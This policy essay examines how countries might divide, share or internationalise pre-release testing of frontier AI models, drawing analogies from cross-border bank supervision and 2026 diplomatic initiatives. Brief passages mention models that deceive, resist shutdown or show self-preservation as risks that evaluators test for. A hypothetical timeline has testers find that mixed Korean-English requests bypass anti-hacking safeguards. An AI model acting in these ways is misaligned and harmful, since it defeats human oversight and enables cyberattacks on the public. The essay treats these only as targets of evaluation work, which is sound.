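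Even a large host country may get only more paperwork. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether the EU's rules will change models elsewhere. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documentation, so nobody outside Europe benefits. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and a separate version for each market would cost too much, so the European standard would become the global one. The second view is more convincing for a fix made in training, but filters that screen a model's answers are easier to vary by country, and a developer could switch on a stricter set only for Europe.

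EU countries have addressed the problems of duplication and small markets by acting together. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, so a developer deals with one authority instead of 27, and Malta has the bargaining power of the whole EU market, just as Germany does. This works because the member states already share a market and a court that can settle their disputes. A small country outside such a bloc may have to accept another country's tests or risk getting the model late.

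## The case for home evaluation with host checks and a host veto

A country that relies on another's tests can still check the tester and refuse a model if it isn't satisfied. Bank supervisors adopted this arrangement, called the dual key, in 1983 and tightened it in 1992. No government has a rule like this for frontier models, so an AI version has to be adapted from the banking documents, only parts of which fit AI well.

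### Which tests belong to the home country and which to the host

The Concordat gave the home country the main responsibility for supervising a branch's solvency, which depends on the whole bank, and the host country the main responsibility for its liquidity, which depends on the local market. A model's ability to help someone make a nerve agent resembles solvency, because it is in the weights and does not vary by country. Other properties are more like liquidity. For example, the accuracy of a model's advice on how to vote in South Korea depends on Korean language and law, which an American tester is poorly placed to judge.

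The division also depends on how the model reaches its users. The developer may serve it from abroad over the internet, a local company may run an unmodified copy on its own computers, or a local partner may adapt the model by retraining it on new data. These roughly match the Concordat's branch, subsidiary and joint venture, although a developer that serves a model from abroad may have no local office at all. A possible division of the tests would be:

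| Subject of the test | Served from abroad | Run by a local company | Adapted by a local partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related capability | Home | Home | Home for the original model; host for the adapted one |
| Cyber capability | Home | Home | Home for the original model; host for the adapted one |
| Behaviour without close oversight | Home | Home for the model; host for tools and permissions added locally | Joint |
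| Safeguards | Home; host checks local languages | Joint | Host |
| Language, law and elections | Host | Host | Host |
| Local infrastructure | Host, with the home country's cyber results | Host, with the home country's cyber results | Host, with the home country's cyber results |

Testing for weapons-related capability is the easiest to assign, as long as nobody changes the model. But if a Korean partner retrains it on a drug company's data, the model may learn new chemistry, and retraining can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends that. South Korea would then be responsible for a test that needs weapons specialists, and it may have few of them. Under the Concordat, a host that could not supervise an establishment was supposed to say so. A host in this position should likewise ask the home country to test the adapted model, though the home country has no power over the partner that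 made it.

A model's cyber skills are the same in every country, but the systems it could attack differ. American testers can establish that a model finds flaws in common types of software, but only the Korean authorities know which of those types Korean hospitals use, so they need fairly detailed results from the home country. To test local infrastructure directly, they would have to let the model attack a copy of a real system, and a developer logging the test through its own interface would learn where that system is weak. The EU can make a developer switch off its logging for this reason, but most hosts would have to negotiate for this.

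A tendency to deceive people or get around restrictions is also in the weights, but it may appear only when the model has certain goals and tools. A Korean bank that lets a model move money may be using it in a way the home testers never tried. The Australian state of New South Wales already expects its own agencies to look for such problems. According to Schwab and colleagues, its assessment framework covers whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. A host could ask any local company that gives a model new powers to check for the same things.

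The table is weakest on safeguards. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied the joint tests that evaluation bodies have run through their international network. In an exercise on AI agents, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A home country that tests mainly in English could therefore miss a failure that a Kenyan tester would notice. But if a request in Kiswahili gets past a model's safeguards, anyone with a translation tool can use the same request, so the local test has found a global fault. Bank supervisors had a similar difficulty, and the 1983 Concordat acknowledged that liquidity and solvency questions "can shade into one another". It required each authority to tell the other about serious problems immediately, which is probably the most useful rule to copy.

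The host country is clearly the right one to test how a model handles its language, law and elections. But a government has an interest in how a model describes an election it is contesting, so an electoral commission would be a better tester of election answers than a ministry. If a model fails a test of local law, the consequences should apply only in that country. Otherwise one country's speech rules could determine what users elsewhere can read.

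### Four questions for a home evaluation body

Under the 1992 standards, a host had to judge the home supervisor separately from the bank. Three of the four standards convert fairly easily into questions about an evaluation body. The other standard, which requires both countries to consent before a bank opens an office, works better as a step in the procedure for each model.

| Question | A good answer | The United States in late 2026 |
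|---|---|---|
| Does it test the whole range of risks? | It tests weapons-related and cyber capability, behaviour and safeguards | Public descriptions include cyber, biological and chemical tests, but not loss of human control |
| Does it have full access? | It can demand the model, a version without refusals and the developer's own results | It can study versions with reduced safeguards, but only if the developer agrees |
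| Will it share the results? | Hosts learn the results, methods and limits before release | Public reports on leading American models have stopped, and foreign governments' access is unclear |
| What happens if an answer is no? | The host has a prepared response short of a ban, and can ban the model if necessary | Each host would have to decide |

In 1992 the main worry behind the banking rule was that home supervisors could not get information from their banks' offices abroad. With a frontier model the problem is reversed, because the home country has most of the information and the host needs it.

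Given these answers, a strict host could not fully accept American testing. But under the 1992 standards, a home authority got credit for actively working to meet them, and a host can make up for some gaps itself. In its 1996 report on cross-border banking, which includes a checklist for judging home supervisors, the Basel Committee told hosts to consider their own abilities too. A host with few resources should demand more of the home supervisor, so two hosts could reasonably judge the same supervisor differently. By this reasoning, Britain could accept American tests that omit loss of control, because AISI can test for that itself. Kenya would need a more complete American test, but it has much less power than Britain to get one.

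Some of the checklist's questions would apply to AI evaluators almost unchanged. It asks whether the home supervisor can verify what the bank tells it, and whether that supervisor has "a track record of taking effective remedial action when problems arise". An evaluation body that finds faults but never gets a developer to fix them would do badly on the second question. The *Proposed Criteria for Assessing the Home Supervisor's Capabilities*, drafted for Hong Kong's own use, started with the home supervisor's legal powers, including whether it could exchange information with hosts.

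Someone has to check what supervisors report. When the Basel Committee surveyed supervisors in 1993 and 1994, it got subjective and incomplete replies that nobody had independently verified. But it declined to rate supervisors itself, because it did not want to appear to give a "seal of approval". Supervisors from offshore financial centres instead made membership of their group partly conditional on a visit by an independent observer, who worked from a list of factual questions. The country under review could comment before the group reached a conclusion.

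The network of evaluation bodies could organise similar visits. Two or three testers from other countries might watch the American centre evaluate a model that is already public, and examine the centre's staffing, methods and access. They would not see the NSA's classified tests, so the visit would leave a large gap in the evidence on cyber capability. A small host would still get better evidence than it could collect alone.

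Rejecting a home authority would hurt a host more with AI models than with banks. The 1992 test applies to the home authority, so a failure affects every bank from that country. A host could reject the banks of one poorly supervised country and still have plenty of others. But if it rejected the American evaluation body, it would lose access to most of the world's frontier models, so a complete ban is a poor response to most failures.

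The banking standards also allowed a host country to admit a bank on restrictive terms if the host supervised the bank itself. A host country could likewise run the missing tests on an AI model, or admit the model only for identified business customers until someone had run them. It could also keep the model out of hospitals and power companies. A ban would make more sense if the home country refused to share anything, or if a test found a serious danger that the developer would not fix.

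### One model from notice to release

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model in the United States, Britain and South Korea. The timetable below allows 30 days for the home country's evaluation and 14 for the hosts' checks, as in the earlier calculation of delay. Britain and South Korea would already have assessed the American evaluation body, and would review that assessment perhaps once a year.

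| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Gives the home evaluation body a near-final model, a version without refusals and its own test results |
| 1 | Home evaluation body | Tells the hosts that testing has begun and when it should end |
| 1–30 | Home evaluation body | Runs the home tests and warns hosts immediately about any serious danger |
| 1–30 | Host evaluation bodies | Prepare local tests and agree with the developer on access |
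| 30 | Home government | Gives provisional consent and sends hosts the results, methods and exact version of the model |
| 31–44 | Host evaluation bodies | Run local tests and repeat a small sample of the home tests |
| 44 | Each host government | Accepts the model, accepts it on conditions, or refuses it and explains why |
| 45 | Developer | Releases the model in the countries that have accepted it |

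On day 36, the South Korean testers find that requests mixing Korean and English get past the safeguards against hacking. They tell the developer and the American evaluation body that day. The Americans try the same method with Spanish and it works there too, so the fault is global and nobody releases the model yet. The developer spends a week improving its filters, both evaluation bodies test the repair, and the developer releases the model in all three countries on about day 50.

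If the South Korean testers had instead found wrong answers about Korean election law, the United States and Britain could have gone ahead on day 45. South Korea could have accepted the model on condition that it refer users with such questions to the electoral commission's website.

If Britain did not reply by day 44, that would count as acceptance. This copies the 1992 rule that an authority which does nothing accepts its usual responsibilities. The deadline would prevent a host from delaying a release indefinitely and make it harder for its ministers to blame Washington afterwards.

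The host would also have to make promises about the information it receives. The 1996 banking report recommended that supervisors carrying out inspections in another country explain the purpose of the visit and promise to use what they learned only for supervision. A British tester could likewise promise not to pass an unreleased model's hacking methods to British intelligence. The Americans would find that promise hard to verify, and the two governments' existing intelligence cooperation might matter more than its wording.

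No country could carry out the whole procedure under present law, because the United States has no formal way to give consent and neither Britain nor South Korea can require official tests before release. At first, the arrangement would depend on the developer's promise to wait for the hosts' answers. Minor updates would also need a much shorter process, perhaps just a notice and the developer's own results, because developers change their models too often to spend 45 days on each change.

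### Supervisory colleges and their record after 2008

Home and host authorities need somewhere to settle these details before a release is imminent. BCCI's supervisory college had shared information, but no one took charge. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders still called for a college for every major international bank. The Basel Committee published principles for running these colleges in 2010 and revised the principles in 2014.

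The home supervisor usually organises the college. A large bank may have a core college for its most important supervisors, who see the most information, and a universal college for a wider group. Many home countries also run a separate crisis management group, which plans what to do if the bank gets into serious trouble.

The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) drew on surveys of home and host supervisors. Both groups reported that information-sharing had improved since 2015, and the vast majority of home supervisors said their colleges assessed risks together in some form. For example, the home supervisor might present its view of the whole bank, ask each host for a view of the local business, and then adjust its own assessment. Some colleges also inspected banks jointly.

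Hosts were less satisfied than home supervisors, particularly with preparations for a crisis. They were also less sure how much their contributions affected the final assessment. But most hosts said they took little or no part in discussions of crisis planning, so the home supervisors were not solely to blame. Laws still limited information sharing, and the usual memoranda of understanding were not binding. Running the colleges also took a lot of home supervisors' time.

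This is encouraging evidence that colleges can improve communication, but weaker evidence that they make banks safer, because the surveys recorded supervisors' opinions and did not compare banks with and without a college. Cooperation went much further in the EU. Alford traces how voluntary arrangements there became binding law and eventually led to a single supervisor within the European Central Bank.

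For AI, one college for each frontier developer would make sense, since a developer's models share staff, methods and often safeguards. There are few such developers, so the number of colleges would be manageable, but the United States would chair most of them. Countries without an evaluation body could get summaries, much as the Basel Committee suggests regular updates for supervisors outside a bank's college.

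The joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied are the nearest thing to an AI college so far. Their study covers the roles of ten member institutes in three published exercises. In each exercise, the institutes that led it also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the 2025 exercise on agents, led by Singapore and the UK, but there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. There is also no record of Canada running a model in any of the exercises, so national income does not fully explain the division of roles, and both countries may have chosen theirs.

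That division of work may be efficient for research on methods, but it would be inadequate for checking a home country's evaluation, since a host that only supplies questions cannot tell whether the home testers ran them properly. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish separately. An AI college would need at least direct access. Publication might have to wait until the developer had fixed any dangerous fault.

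*How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators* (Bennett, 2026) proposes borrowing Basel's methods for online safety. Bennett, a former head of international online safety at the British regulator Ofcom, wrote it after xAI's chatbot Grok had been used to make fake nude images of people. Regulators in several countries had pursued the company with little coordination. Under the proposal, regulators could agree on when companies must assess risks, how to judge the assessments, and what to do about poor ones, even though their countries disagree about what speech should be illegal. They would also share intelligence about the companies they all supervise. Bennett does not want a new international organisation or a single set of rules.

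Agreement should be easier for frontier models in one respect, because governments disagree much less about nerve agents than about speech. But the proposal is mainly a way for host countries to act together against a company based elsewhere. It gives no special role to the American authorities, whereas the Basel system depends on the home supervisor sharing what it knows. A group of hosts could bargain better with xAI than any single host, but could still lack information that only the home country can demand.

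### What mutual recognition of tests would require

A host that trusts the home country's work could go further and accept the home country's results instead of producing its own. When each country does this for the other, the arrangement is called mutual recognition. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) reports that promoting mutual recognition was one of the original purposes of the network of evaluation bodies. The network has since concentrated on methods, which have to come before mutual recognition.

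Two honest testers can get very different results from the same model. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20%, while one who allows ten and counts the task as completed if any attempt works will report 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A government that read only these figures might think they came from different models. Guidance from UK AISI therefore covers the settings testers use to generate answers, how they score them, and how hard they try to bring out a model's abilities.

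Even with comparable results, governments must still decide how to act on them. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, 21 provisions called for safety testing, but most provisions on evaluation set no threshold for failure. Countries could recognise each other's measurements without agreeing on a pass mark. For example, Britain might accept an American finding that a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and decide for itself whether that is too dangerous. This would remove most of the duplicated testing.

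EU banking law also attached conditions to recognition. In the recitals reproduced by Lexploria, a bank's financial subsidiaries could benefit only if the supervision of their parent covered them too. The rules on supervision in *Principles and Technical Instruments for Prudential Supervision* (2000) required authorities to give each other information about banks' management, ownership, liquidity and solvency. An AI agreement would need similar conditions:

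- The certificate names the exact version of the model and lapses after a significant change.
- The accepting country can see the methods and detailed results, and can repeat a sample of the tests.
- Recognition covers named risks, so a country can accept another's biological tests without accepting its tests of behaviour.
- Either country can suspend the agreement quickly if it loses confidence in the other's evaluation body.

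Interest in comparable tests extends beyond America's allies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, a forum based in China, calls for evaluations whose evidence other countries can compare and review. It assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical safety and evaluation. Mutual recognition is therefore likely to begin between a few countries with experienced testers. Most others would recognize those countries' tests without having any of their own to offer in return.

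### Whether a host would ever refuse

A veto does little if governments are afraid to use it. When companies and hospitals want the newest model, ministers will look for reasons to let it in. The Bank of England's long tolerance of BCCI shows that an authority can hesitate to act against a foreign firm even when it has good grounds and the legal powers to do so.

American banking history gives the objection some support. In 1986 GAO recommended that American agencies assess the home supervisor whenever a foreign bank applied for an office, but Congress did not make this a legal condition of entry until 1991.

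Many banks passed the test once it became law. GAO's *Foreign Banks* reports that the Federal Reserve had approved 45 applications by 29 January 1996, about four years after the law passed, and that the Federal Reserve's own staff thought the process took too long. The number of approvals does not show how many banks the test kept out, because a bank that expects to fail may withdraw its application or never apply.

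The treatment of Chinese banks is better evidence that the test had force. No mainland Chinese bank won approval for a new American branch under the 1991 law until November 2007, when the Federal Reserve let China Merchants Bank open one in New York. The United States had kept some of the world's biggest banks waiting for years. China still did not fully meet the standard, but it had set up a dedicated bank regulator, and the Federal Reserve accepted that the Chinese authorities were actively working towards consolidated supervision.

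Hosts can also expel a bank they have already admitted. In November 1995 American regulators ordered Daiwa Bank of Japan to end its American business within three months, after it concealed $1.1 billion of trading losses in New York. But expulsion is not automatic. Under the American rule in BankersOnline's *Criteria for evaluating U.S. operations of foreign banks*, if the Federal Reserve finds that an established bank lacks adequate home supervision, it must consider published criteria before deciding whether the bank can continue operating.

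So hosts do refuse, at least when they are as large as the United States and have other banks to choose from. A small country that wants a frontier model has less bargaining power and less time. At the rate METR measured, the length of tasks AI can complete grows about tenfold in a year, so even one year's refusal would leave the country's businesses with much weaker tools than their competitors. The country could turn to a rival developer if the problem were with one model, but it would have few alternatives if the problem were with the American evaluation body.

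A narrow refusal is easier to sustain. A host might block one feature, or bar hospitals from using a model until its developer fixes a particular fault, and most users would barely notice. Italy's dispute with OpenAI lasted about four weeks because the regulator asked for changes the company could make quickly. Several hosts could also agree on conditions through a college and refuse together, so a developer would lose more revenue by leaving them all out.

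## The case for an international evaluator

Even if several host countries refuse a model together, they still depend on the home country for most of what they know about it. An international evaluator would test models, or check the national bodies that test them, on behalf of every country that uses them. No such body exists for AI, but researchers have proposed several designs, and diplomats were discussing parts of the idea in late 2026.

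The main argument is that a model could cause global harm, for example by helping someone start a pandemic, while a tester that answers to one country will always be biased. An American tester might go easy on a company whose exports matter to Washington, and a French one might be hard on the same company because it competes with Mistral. Even an honest tester could be biased in this way if it had its own country's voters in mind when deciding which risks to study first and how much delay to accept.

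Small countries would probably gain the most, because an international body could give Barbados the same findings as Germany. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in July, was the first discussion of AI that 111 of the countries there had joined, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and summarises two further reasons for an agreement. The supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders, so no country can easily check on its own who is training what. Competition can also push each country to neglect safety for fear of falling behind, and a rule that applied to all of them would reduce that fear.

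### Three proposed designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body certify countries. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of evaluation bodies would audit models. Belfield proposes combining domestic regulation with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

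| | Trager and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the international arrangement checks | Each country's regulation of AI | Each model above a computing threshold | Companies and data centres, against shared standards |
| Who tests the models | National authorities | The network of evaluation bodies | National evaluation bodies |
| Penalty for failure | Limits on trade in AI products and chips | A pause in the model's development | No large purchases of advanced chips |

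### Certifying countries

Under the certification proposal, governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country met them, and would certify countries rather than companies or models. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Enforcing the trade limits would be a condition of certification.

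Aviation has a similar arrangement, in which the International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments' oversight of airlines and national authorities inspect the aircraft. For AI, certification would be a shared version of the 1992 banking test. One team would judge the American evaluation body for Britain, South Korea and Kenya, which would no longer each have to do it themselves. The models would stay in the home country.

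Scholefield and colleagues cite research in which treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and included a means of enforcement. That supports using trade limits, although governments may be more willing to sign an enforceable treaty when they already intend to comply.

The penalty would work much better against small countries than against the United States. A small country without a certificate would lose customers and perhaps chips. If the organisation withdrew the American certificate, its other members would lose access to most of the world's frontier models, so it would have a strong reason to certify the United States whatever it found. The organisation's main advantage over separate host countries is that the United States would find it harder to retaliate against any one country for a joint decision.

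### Auditing models under a treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty covering models above a threshold of training computation. Evaluation bodies would get grey-box or white-box access, test these models at intervals during development, and assess the risk of misuse. If they found an unacceptable risk, member governments would have to ensure that development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used, and customs records, satellite images and inspections would help find undeclared training. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

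The evaluation bodies would set the threshold and revise it. Other proposals in the review put it between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. By Belfield's figures, the lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent story, while GPT-4 used only twice as much computation as the highest. Researchers also disagree about whether to count computation used after the main training run. If the treaty didn't count it, a developer could stop the main run just below the threshold and improve the model afterwards.

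Deciding who tests which model is a harder problem. Research cited in the review suggests that an evaluation body may be able to run tests that require deep access and security clearance only on models from its own country. Bodies in other countries would then have to accept its results through mutual recognition. American officials would still run the most sensitive tests on American models, and the treaty would add common methods and a duty to act on the results. That would be a large improvement on voluntary testing, but it would not remove the partiality that the proposal is meant to address. The recommended provisions also include no rule for settling disagreements, such as when the British body wants a pause and the American one does not.

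### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In Belfield's plan, national regulators would approve releases under "release gate regulation". An International AI Agency would develop shared standards, monitor whether companies and data centres followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. This last task is modelled on the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as policing it. It would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join.

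The agency could grow in stages out of the network of evaluation bodies. Governments would first agree on standards, and monitoring could begin with simple checks on whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later, monitors might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The monitor would learn only that the chip was in use, not what it was doing. Inspections inside data centres would come last.

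Access to chips would be the incentive to cooperate. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain, and the chips go out of date too quickly for a country to rely on a stockpile. A threat to withhold chips works on countries that have to import them, but it gives the agency little influence over the United States, which helps to control the supply.

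Belfield points out that frontier training needs huge, visible data centres, in reply to critics who say software is too intangible for nuclear-style inspection. He accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power or across many sites.

The nuclear comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the IAEA's compulsory inspections mainly check that a country has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. They do not decide whether a reactor is safe to switch on, which is closer to the purpose of a pre-deployment evaluation. Second, the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige its five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, to accept the full inspections it requires of other members, although all five have opened some civilian sites voluntarily. If an AI treaty exempted the same countries,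 its agency would have no right to inspect the places where most frontier models are made.

### How Europe created a single bank supervisor

Euro area governments have handed much of their bank supervision to an international body. In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of about 120 banking groups, which held more than 80% of the euro area's banking assets. National authorities continued to supervise the smaller banks, under the ECB's general oversight. The ECB can demand information, inspect a bank, order it to hold more capital and withdraw its licence.

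It took a crisis for euro-area countries to agree to a single bank supervisor. By 2012 Ireland and Spain had needed outside loans because of their failing banks, and investors doubted both governments and banks, since each might have to rescue the other. That June, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks once a single supervisor was in place. Countries with weak banks wanted the money, and countries such as Germany, which would provide much of it, wanted supervision they could trust. Germany also resisted central supervision of its many small savings banks, and the size threshold for central supervision left most of them with the national authority.

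The legal work was unusually easy because the EU's treaties already let its governments give the ECB supervisory tasks by unanimous agreement, without negotiating a new treaty. The countries also shared a currency, a central bank, most of their banking rules and a court that could settle disputes.

The ECB retained national supervisors' knowledge by having joint teams of ECB and national staff supervise each large bank, usually led by someone from outside the bank's home country. Before the ECB took over supervision, it and the national authorities examined 130 banks using common methods and found that 25 of them were short of capital by a total of €25 billion. Part of that shortfall came from a simulated recession, so not all of it reflects problems that national supervisors had missed.

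An equivalent of banking's joint teams is feasible for frontier AI, because experienced testers from several countries could work on one model. But almost none of the other conditions are in place. No common court covers the United States, China and Europe, and no rescue fund gives the home countries a reason to accept supervision. Even in banking, the change applied only within the participating countries. The ECB is the home authority for a French bank in New York and a host authority for an American bank's subsidiary in Frankfurt, so it still has to cooperate with the Federal Reserve much as national supervisors did.

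### How firms might respond

A single supervisor may also lead the firms it supervises to change their structure. *Multinational Banks and Supranational Supervision* (Calzolari, Colliard and Lóránth, 2019) presents a mathematical model of a bank that can run its foreign business as a branch or a subsidiary. In the model, national supervisors coordinate badly, and a supranational supervisor reduces the public cost of a failure if the bank's structure stays the same. But the bank can convert a subsidiary into a branch, or the reverse, to reduce monitoring, which in some cases leaves the public worse off than under national supervision.

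The result is theoretical, so it shows what can happen, not how often. Banks take supervision into account when they reorganise, though not always to avoid a stronger supervisor. Nordea, a large Nordic bank, turned its main foreign subsidiaries into branches in 2017. A year later it moved its head office from Stockholm to Helsinki, which brought it under the European Central Bank's supervision. It expected the move to save money on regulatory fees.

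An AI developer has fewer local offices to rearrange than a bank, but it could restructure its models to avoid evaluation. If the rules covered only models above a certain threshold, it might offer a system of several smaller models that each fell below it. An international evaluator would need the power to test the whole system, much as consolidated supervision covers a whole banking group.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

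France launched the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy published the next day, lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. By 23 November, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government.

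The signatories of the Paris Call commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which could help host countries that now see no results. But developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Oversight stays with "competent national authorities". The declaration therefore supports common methods but does not create an international evaluator. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak.

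Britain wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. It does not specify who would appoint the experts or whether they would see a model before release. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which might help small host countries sooner than the compact would. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

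At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include common approaches to testing and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted governments to develop it within a year. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Of the four initiatives, this proposal is the closest to an international evaluator, but it is a non-binding request, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

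The United States and China have been holding their own talks on AI. After a summit in September, they planned a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither account mentions letting anyone else test the two countries' models.

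### Secrecy, speed and consent

Deep access would carry greater security risks with an international team, which might include testers from countries that spy on each other. Companies might also resist. Belfield notes that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets.

An international evaluator could avoid most of the secrecy problem by certifying countries, because it wouldn't need access to a model. For direct testing, its team could work in a secure building in the home country, use an interface that the developer controls, and take away only the results. Some tests also reveal much less than others. Testing whether a model obeys an order to shut down, for example, reveals much less than testing whether it can attack a particular power grid. The international team could therefore leave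 the most secret work to national agencies, though other countries would then have to trust the home country's tests of cyber capability, one of the risks most likely to cross borders.

Speed is a problem mainly while governments are setting the body up. The IAEA had existed for about thirteen years before governments agreed on the standard terms for its inspections. The ECB began supervising banks 28 months after leaders decided in 2012 that it should, even though it already had a treaty and a building, and a crisis added urgency. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 110 days, it would grow more than 200-fold in 28 months. Supporters can reply that the existing evaluation bodies could start joint work under a simple agreement and leave the treaty for later. Once that work was under way, one shared evaluation should take less of a developer's time than several national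 ones.

The most serious obstacle is getting countries to consent. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios said that worries about control of AI were no reason to constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). China called for shared global governance at the same meeting (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026), but that is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign testers examine an unreleased Chinese model.

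Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely than a worldwide one. It would cover most frontier models, but it would need American consent, and the US government might see strict tests as a handicap against Chinese competitors. Without the United States, the members would be host countries whose main influence is access to their markets. Macron has argued that developers should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to sell in a market. Developers could find that condition hard to ignore if a large group of countries imposed it.

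The home countries might also benefit, because an international evaluator could give the United States its first reliable look at Chinese models before release and give China the same view of American ones. Some American developers are asking for more cooperation than their government is. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council for systems that let countries assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

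A narrow agreement would still need a test whose results rival governments trusted. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. A government that wanted to protect its own developer could therefore dismiss a high score. As a hypothetical alternative, Righetti suggests a controlled trial to test whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. The US and Chinese governments would find that result harder to dismiss, especially if their own scientists had designed the trial together.

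## Whether a home country will test for harm that falls abroad

Supporters of home-country evaluation assume that the home country's tests will protect everyone, but people who prefer host tests, a host veto or an international body doubt it. A competent, honest American evaluation body can still test too little for harm to people in Nairobi or Seoul, because Americans pay for the evaluation and foreigners get much of the protection.

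Economists have studied the same problem in bank supervision. Beck (2016) points out in *Cross-border bank regulation after the crisis* that national supervisors must by law put financial stability in their own country first. They may therefore give little weight to losses their decisions cause abroad.

### An example with one home country and ten hosts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of causing damage of 100, so the expected damage is 10. A thorough evaluation and the fixes it prompts cost 2 and halve the risk. They prevent 5 in expected damage, so the world gains 3. But 30% of the damage would fall on the home country and 7% on each of ten host countries.

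| Who pays for the evaluation | Share of damage | Expected saving | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home country alone | 30% | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| One host alone | 7% | 0.35 | 2 | No |
| Ten hosts together | 70% | 3.5 | 2 | Yes |
| All eleven countries together | 100% | 5 | 2 | Yes |

If each government considers only its own costs and savings, neither the home country nor any host will test the model. A law requiring every host to run the full evaluation would get the model tested, but it would cost 20 and save only 5 unless the repeated tests found something new.

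The countries could do much better by sharing the cost. The home country is 0.5 short of breaking even, so the ten hosts could close the gap by paying 0.05 each, and each would save 0.35. But every host would rather let the other nine pay. Beck describes research showing that when governments negotiate over a failed bank's losses, each has a reason to understate its own share of the problem, so together they contribute too little money.

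Something similar happened in 2008 to Fortis, a bank with large businesses in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The three governments first put in capital together, but when that failed to calm the markets, each took charge of the part in its own country (Beck, Todorov and Wagner, *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, 2014). Agreeing on each country's share in advance works better, according to other research that Beck cites. For AI, that would mean setting each country's contribution before anyone knew which model was dangerous or whom it threatened.

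Some evidence from banking suggests that cooperation between countries is worthwhile. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) reports that banks can become more stable when their supervisors cooperate across borders, though not necessarily the largest banks. Banks may also move risky lending to countries outside the arrangement. An AI developer might likewise release a model of doubtful safety first in countries that had not joined an evaluation agreement.

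The result changes if the home country bears more than 40% of the damage, because it then saves more than the evaluation's cost of 2. At 45%, for instance, it saves 2.25, so it runs the evaluation in its own interest, and the hosts save 2.75 without paying anything. Supporters of home-country evaluation would then be right that a single government's test protects everyone.

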